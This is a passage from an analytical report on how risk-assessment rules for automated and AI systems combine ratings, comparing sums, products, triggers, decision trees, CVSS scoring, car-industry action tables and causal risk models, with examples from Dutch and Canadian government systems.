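These conditions act on successive steps towards the same harm, so their effects should roughly multiply, as in the two-stage disease in the first section. Selecting parents for review in a biased way is unfair but seldom ruinous if the review ends in a corrected form, and far worse if it can end in a debt that the parent can't pay, understand or challenge.

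Dutch officials filling in a form about the model alone could truthfully have answered that it supported staff and refused nobody. IRCC gives the same reason for its mild answers. There is no evidence that the Canadian system does comparable damage, but the Dutch case shows that a system doesn't merit a low rating just because it only sorts cases. The rating also has to reflect what happens to the people the software doesn't clear.

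Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the Dutch staff who reviewed high-scoring applications got no information about why the score was high. In Canada, IRCC counts something similar as a safeguard, because visa officers who don't know the sorting rules or the system's analysis are less likely to be swayed by them. Not knowing the reasons protects an applicant if the officer decides afresh, unaware that software singled out the file. But if the officer knows that the file is "high risk" and not why, the applicant is under suspicion on grounds nobody can check. A checklist that assigned fixed points to "staff don't see the system's reasoning" would either raise the risk score in both countries or lower it in both, and would be wrong in one of them.

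### Why failures can't settle the question

Inquiries investigate systems because they caused harm, and nobody counts the similar systems that didn't, so their reports can't be used to work out how often a combination of features leads to failure. Suppose ten known failures all involved automated decisions, weak checks and slow appeals. If only 12 systems have all three features, 83% of them failed, and an assessor should treat the combination as an emergency. If 1,000 systems have them, 1% failed.

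A feature can also turn up in every failure because it is common. If nine in ten agencies have slow appeals, about nine in ten failures will include slow appeals even if they make no difference. An inquiry starts from the disaster and works backwards, so it will nearly always find a chain of conditions. Robodebt's list of conditions could be longer or shorter depending on whether one counts the budget pressure, the ministers' attitudes or the design of the letters, and with a long enough list, every failure is a unique combination.

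Known failures are also an unrepresentative sample because people are more likely to spot a debt notice than a missed increase like the one in the employment insurance example. Lists of known failures will therefore contain more false debts than missed increases, whichever is more common in reality.

Epidemiologists can detect interactions from cases alone, and in principle their method could work on a large enough collection of failures. If two factors occur independently among all systems, and their effects on a rare harm multiply, they should also be unrelated among the failures. Suppose that of 100 failures, 40 had both factors, 40 had neither, 10 had only the first, and 10 had only the second. The odds ratio is (40 × 40) ÷ (10 × 10) = 16, so the joint risk would be 16 times what multiplication predicts. This conclusion depends entirely on the factors being independent among all systems.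 An agency that cuts back on human review to save money has probably cut back on appeals too, so the two cutbacks would appear together among the failures even if neither made the other more harmful.

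## Scoring rules that represent combinations

Officials who don't trust a point sum can combine the same answers in other ways. Suppose they rate two systems from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, on the severity of possible harm, the number of people exposed and the weakness of recourse. System P scores 5, 5 and 2, so it could do extreme harm to a great many people, but those people would have fairly good ways to get mistakes corrected. System Q scores 4, 4 and 4.

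| Rule | P | Q | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Sum, plus 3 points if all three ratings are at least 4 | 12 | 15 | Q |
| Product | 50 | 64 | Q |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 3.7 | 4.0 | Q |
| Maximum | 5 | 4 | P |
| Trigger: severity is 5 | Flagged | Not flagged | P |
| Trigger: all three ratings are at least 4 | Not flagged | Flagged | Q |

The ratings alone aren't enough to determine which system is more dangerous. If an appeal can undo the harm, P's good recourse protects people and Q is probably worse, but if the harm is permanent, recourse helps much less and P is worse. Every rule in the table includes an assumption about how much recourse helps, even if its designer didn't consider the question.

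### Extra points for named combinations

The smallest change to an additive checklist is to add extra points when certain answers occur together. Silva, Teixeira and Lima (2026), in *AI in Insurance*, did this for a life insurance questionnaire. An applicant's score starts at zero and rises with each unfavourable answer, and some combinations of related answers raise it further.

The designer needs one extra number for each combination, and can limit the list to combinations with a known mechanism. But bonuses accumulate when the combinations overlap. If every pair among five related problems earns a bonus, there are ten bonuses, four of which are added by the fifth problem. The insurance score can also only increase, so it can't correct for two answers that partly measure the same thing, like the two blood sugar tests described earlier.

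Silva and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 85 invented applicants, whose "true" risk they calculated by adding up the weights of the answers to every available question. Scores from a fixed form with 30 questions had a correlation of 0.9 with this true risk, and scores from a version in which GPT-4.1 chose about 15 questions had a correlation of 0.7. The test therefore measures how well a short questionnaire reproduces a long one, not how well it predicts illness or death. If the true scores left out the bonuses, as the description suggests, every bonus would have counted as an error.

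### Multiplying the ratings

A product ranks Q above P because it gives higher scores to systems that are bad in every respect. The usual objection is that these ratings only give an order. A severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established how much worse. If officials had labelled the top level 6 instead of 5, P's product would rise to 72 and overtake Q's 64, even though neither system had changed.

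This objection is fair, but it also applies to sums. The same new label raises P's sum to 14 and breaks the tie. A maximum rule is less sensitive to labels, though it still assumes that a 5 for severity is comparable with a 5 for exposure. A trigger needs only the order of the levels within each scale.

Adding the labels sometimes compares risks correctly when multiplying them does not. Suppose each level on every scale stands for ten times as much as the level below. The underlying amounts are then 10,000, 10,000 and 10 for P, and 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 for Q. Multiplying these amounts gives a billion for both, so P and Q are equally risky. Their labels have the same sum but different products, so multiplying the labels would wrongly rank one as riskier.

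Multiplying ratings can also let one low rating outweigh two very high ones. A system rated 5, 5 and 1 has a product of 25, less than the 27 of a system rated 3, 3 and 3. On a scale that starts at 0, the first system's product could be 0. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject multiplication as a universal rule for this reason. For example, an AI system with no direct access to outside tools can still do harm through people who act on its advice, so a rating of 0 for access should not reduce its overall risk score to 0.

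A score that multiplies separate ratings cannot flag two dangerous pairs of problems while passing the two harmless pairs made from the same four problems. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the impossibility proof for point sums also applies to products.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a more flexible formula, a logistic curve with a separate term for each pair of factors. For the 65 risk questions in the Canadian tool, it would need 2,146 coefficients, including the constant. They present it only as an illustration and have not fitted it to data. They also warn that a positive coefficient for a pair doesn't guarantee a positive interaction in the final score. For example, if the curve gives 88% with neither factor and 95% with either one alone, adding both 7-point increases would give 102%. The curve can't exceed 100%, so the two factors together must raise the score by less than the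 sum of their separate increases, even if the pair's coefficient is positive.

Multiplication is legitimate when the factors are real quantities, such as probabilities and numbers of people. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call the sum of such products over all possible harms expected risk. Like the product of ratings in the earlier comparison with the Turing proposal, expected risk gives rare catastrophes little weight. A one in ten million chance of killing a million people comes to 0.1 expected deaths, while a 50% chance of killing one person comes to 0.5. Some people would accept that ranking, but a regulator who puts avoiding catastrophes above almost everything else would not.

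### Grading AI models

The grading tool in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, whose worst-case option the first section mentioned, also uses a geometric mean. It covers 18 models and uses 1,188 test items to address the four large-scale risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

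The tool scores a model's responses to several altered versions of each item, including one set in a realistic work scenario. The models' overall scores are 14 to 37 points lower with the worst-case rule than with the average. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72 out of 100, but Gemma's worst-case score is 50 and Llama's is 36.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five versions of an item 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. The rule is also sensitive to faulty test items, since a single altered version containing a worse request than the original can determine the score. A human judge found that 83% of sampled alterations kept the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did.

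The tool combines safety and capability using the formula s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is a capability index and w is a weight the user picks. Higher results are better. The table uses equal weights (w = 0.5) and adds an alternative that multiplies the two dangers: 100 − √((100 − s) × c).

| Safety | Capability | Tool's formula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
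| 90 | 80 | 42 | 72 |
| 10 | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| 10 | 80 | 14 | 15 |

Under the tool's formula, greater capability lowers the safe model's grade by 42 points and the unsafe model's by only 14. One might expect the opposite, since a tendency to help with cyberattacks matters more in a model that is good at them. The alternative gives the expected pattern. The difference arises because the tool multiplies two good qualities, safety and lack of capability, so a low score on either lowers the grade. That may be sensible for someone who suspects that safety tests miss a lot, because a capable model could then be dangerous despite a good safety score. But multiplying scores doesn't guarantee the interaction a designer intends.

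The researchers checked that AI judges agreed with human graders about as well as humans agreed with each other. They also surveyed 21 users, and only ten said they understood what the score does not represent. They did not compare the grades with later harm.

### Trigger rules

A trigger needs evidence only about the cases it covers, as with the cardiologists' rule for two heart muscle diseases. A checkable mechanism may be enough, as in the three-condition rule for AI agents.

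Three ratings from 1 to 5 give 125 possible profiles. The severity trigger flags 25 of them, and the trigger for all three ratings flags eight. Together they flag 29, because four profiles meet both conditions. A sum with a cut-off of 12 also flags P and Q, but only 20 profiles in total, so triggers aren't necessarily more selective than a sum.

The two methods disagree about 21 profiles. The triggers flag 15 that the sum misses, including 5, 1, 1 (extreme harm to very few people, who have excellent recourse). They miss six that the sum flags, including 4, 5, 3, where one rating falls just short of the second trigger's condition. A designer can add triggers to catch these, but each one adds false alarms, and designers can only write triggers for combinations they have thought of.

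Gasiola and colleagues describe a related approach called severity-first. A regulator sets a minimum severity and estimates probability only for systems above it, which saves effort because probabilities are often hard to estimate. Starting with probability would select different systems. They argue that the EU's AI Act implicitly puts severity first, since its list of high-risk uses contains those that could cause severe harm, and a listed system can then be exempted if it poses little risk in practice.

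Severity-first scoring handles frequent mild harm poorly. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts whose slight effects on a user's mental health add up over time. An assessor who rates one post at a time would never reach the second stage.

### Decision trees

Assessors can also work through a tree of questions, like the classification trees used to predict violence. For P and Q, the first question could be whether an appeal can undo the harm. If it can, assessors next consider recourse and rate Q higher. If it can't, they next consider severity and rate P higher. This is the only rule discussed so far that changes its ranking of these two systems for a stated reason.

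A full table needs an entry for every combination of ratings. With five levels per rating, three ratings produce 125 entries and ten produce nearly ten million. Experts can't judge that many profiles, so they have to group answers that seem equivalent. The most thorough public example of this grouping comes from computer security.

### How security specialists replaced a formula

Organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. According to CVSS-SIG, the group that maintains the system, designers working on version 2 already had to deal with problems from multiplying in the formula, a shortage of high scores and too many different flaws with the same score.

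CVSS version 3 used a complicated equation to turn eight answers into a score. Its designers had experts sort some real flaws into five severity levels, then looked for an equation that fitted those judgements. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* objects that the formula has no proper justification and that the scores do not correlate with which flaws attackers exploit. Some critics had worked on CVSS, including Manion (*Desperately Seeking Severity*, 2017). TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that Manion's colleagues at his institute thought too many organisations used the basic score to judge their own risk.

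The equation's scores agreed with its maintainers' judgments. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked 12 experts from the group that maintains the equation to compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. The researchers combined the answers by voting, then looked for the set of scores that fitted the experts' ordering and was closest to the official scores. These scores differed from the official ones by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

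Mell and colleagues conclude that people can safely use the equation without understanding how it works. Their test does not fully support this conclusion, because choosing the closest possible set of scores minimizes the gap, and agreement with the people who maintain a formula is not evidence that it predicts attacks. Users are also less consistent than the equation. In a follow-up survey, 59 people re-rated flaws, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before.

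Version 4 appeared on 1 November 2023, according to NVD, the US database. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how the designers replaced the equation:

1. They sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups.
2. Experts compared the groups and judged which was more severe.
3. The method that ranks chess players from their wins and losses turned those judgements into a single order.
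4. Five members of the group, which has more than 30, marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the designers took the average.
5. The designers assigned scores within each level, then made small adjustments so that any changed answer would change the score.

Comparing every pair of 270 groups takes 36,315 judgements, which is a lot of work, but a team of volunteers can share it. The designers also split a question in two. In version 3, a flaw that was hard to exploit because of strong defences received the same answer, and therefore the same reduction, as one that depended on lucky timing, so changing the formula could not have separated the two cases.

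*CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the conditions that define the groups. One condition puts a flaw in the top category only if an attacker can exploit it over a network, without an account and without any action by a user. The six sets of conditions have 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2 levels, which gives 324 combinations, but 54 of these are self-contradictory, so the designers need only 270 groups.

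One of the six sets records whether the flaw seriously damages secrecy, accuracy or availability in an organisation that especially needs that same property. A flaw that exposes data doesn't qualify just because the organisation needs its data to be accurate. This is the same pattern as in the impossibility proof, so no sum of points for the separate answers could reproduce it. Security teams already use a rule of this kind.

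CERT/CC then uses its own method, SSVC, to convert the six sets into a severity rating with decision tables, without using numbers at any stage. It reports that the tables give the same ratings as the official calculator. If so, they are no more accurate than the calculator, but they are easier to inspect, and nobody can mistake a rating of "high" for a measurement to one decimal place. CERT/CC describes SSVC as a complement to CVSS rather than a replacement.

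FIRST warns that the basic version 4 score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The redesign makes the system's expert judgements easier to trace, but it doesn't test them against attacks.

### Action tables in car manufacturing

Engineers had similar problems with multiplied scores. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a part can fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For decades, teams multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

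Multiplying the three ratings gives a failure rated 10, 5 and 2 the same score, 100, as one rated 5, 5 and 4, although the first could kill a driver and the second might only disable the air conditioning. In 2019 an American and a German car industry body published a joint handbook that replaced this score with tables, which assign each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity counts most in the tables, so the first failure gets a higher priority than the second.

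The tables still use the ratings, and engineers may still disagree about them. The tables also sort failures into only three levels, so a team with many high-priority failures must rank them another way. No published study seems to show whether the change has made cars fail less often. Researchers have also adapted the older method to AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from safety-critical industries, cites a version for assessing fairness.

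### Models of how harm happens

Causal models replace ratings with a sequence of events. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from an event, such as a wrong decision, and traces what could happen next.

Suppose system P makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year that cost people $10,000 each, and appeals recover 90% of the money, so people lose $1 million. System Q makes 500 wrong decisions that cost $5,000 each, and appeals recover 20%, so people lose $2 million. Q is twice as harmful. If appeals came too late to recover anything, P would cause $10 million in losses and Q would cause $2.5 million. The model ranks the systems differently in the two cases because it multiplies each system's losses by the share that appeals don't recover.

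A simple fault tree often assumes that safeguards fail independently. If a reviewer and an appeals officer each miss 10% of errors, this assumption implies that 1% of errors get past both. But if both rely on the same misleading summary, the appeals officer might miss 60% of the errors that got past the reviewer, so 6% of all errors would get past both. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence because it gives each event a separate probability for every combination of its direct causes. The number of probabilities grows quickly, and an event with ten yes/no causes needs 1,024 of them.

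*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses causal models for cyberattacks that AI makes easier. The models estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. Expected damage is the product of these four, so if AI doubled each one, expected damage would rise sixteenfold. Tests of one capability at a time could miss this, and Murray and colleagues cite such interactions as a reason to build the models.

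Because data are scarce, experts estimate most of the numbers, giving a range for each. A computer then draws thousands of values from those ranges to show how uncertain the result is. If each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction.

Murray and colleagues say that there is too little data on actual harm from AI to validate such models properly. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms, such as disruption to the labour market. The method's advantage over a rating is that its predictions can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage stays the same, its designers know that something is wrong.

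*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is less precise. Assessors describe how each capability of a system could lead to harm and assign that harm one of six severity levels. In their summary of the method, Murray and colleagues like its thoroughness but say it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### Scenarios from climate research

The method that *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* adapts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also starts from interactions, but uses no numbers. It sorts risk factors into four kinds:

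- hazards, the sources of harm
- exposure, what the hazards could affect
- vulnerability, what makes those people or things easier to harm
- response, the measures that reduce the risk

Its example is software that predicts reoffending. Opaque software and poor training data are hazards that together can lead to discrimination. A defendant's poverty or ethnicity can add vulnerability. Assessors judge likelihood from the hazards and the responses, and severity from the hazards, exposure and vulnerability. They then weigh the overall risk against the benefits.

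This method gives assessors a good list of places to look for combinations. But it has no rule for how much worse a combination makes things, so two teams with the same facts could reach different conclusions. It is also unclear where to put recourse, because an appeal usually reduces harm after a mistake, but the method counts responses only under likelihood. And the last step brings back compensation, because large benefits can outweigh a serious risk even when the people who benefit are not the ones at risk.

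### Testing the rules against outcomes

Total scores, single-sign triggers, equations with interaction terms and classification trees have all been tested against outcomes in medicine or forensic psychology. None of the AI proposals described here has been tested this way.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) presents a severity-based method that uses expert annotations from AIAAIC, a database of AI incidents. Incident records can help to rank kinds of harm, but, like inquiries into known failures, they omit systems that did not fail. A rule that rated every system as dangerous would therefore look perfect when tested against them.

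The tally suggested earlier for AI offices could also compare these rules with little extra work, because the sum, product, maximum and triggers can all use the same ratings. But the comparison would take a long time, because only systems that the rules place at different levels help to choose between them. If two rules gave different levels to 5% of 1,000 systems, and a tenth of those systems caused serious harm, the office would have five harmful cases to base its choice on.

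### Are complex rules easier to manipulate?

The best argument for a plain sum is that everyone can follow it, while the assumptions in a complex rule may be harder to see and clever applicants may find more to exploit. This is partly true, since few people could check a Bayesian network with hundreds of probabilities, and Mell and colleagues describe the version 3 equation for scoring software flaws as hard to understand.

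A simple rule can represent a combination. "Flag the system if all three ratings are at least 4" is easier to explain than the Canadian form's 65 weights, percentage band and deduction. The students who tried that form could see the points it assigned but didn't understand them.

A score is easier to manipulate when a team has to change fewer answers. P's team can get below a cut-off of 12 by lowering any one rating by a single step. Under Australia's rule, the team has to lower both severity and exposure to bring P's maximum from 5 to 4. The team can avoid either of the two triggers in the table by lowering only one rating.

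A weakness of multiplying ratings is that a one-point reduction shrinks the product more when the rating is already low. Lowering P's severity from 5 to 4 cuts its product by a fifth, but lowering its recourse rating from 2 to 1 cuts it in half. A team that wanted a better score would therefore exaggerate what the system already does well, where a reviewer might be least suspicious.

A rule that prevents false improvements in a score can also leave the score unchanged when a system really improves. If P's designers made its harms less severe without reducing the number of people exposed, the maximum would stay at 5.

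Gasiola and colleagues worry more about the inputs. They call it "risk hacking" to choose a measurement method that produces a lower risk. For example, a company whose chatbot has a million conversations a year could report that it causes harm in one conversation in 100,000, which sounds negligible, instead of about ten times a year. It could also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Either choice would lower a sum of points as easily as a product.

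They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, so that a company can't report only the most flattering one. Reviewers also need to know which answers to check. With a trigger, an office can publish the answers that set the level, or the one that fell just short of triggering it, and the reviewer can ask for evidence on those first. With a sum of 65 answers, any of them might be the reason a system falls just below the cut-off.
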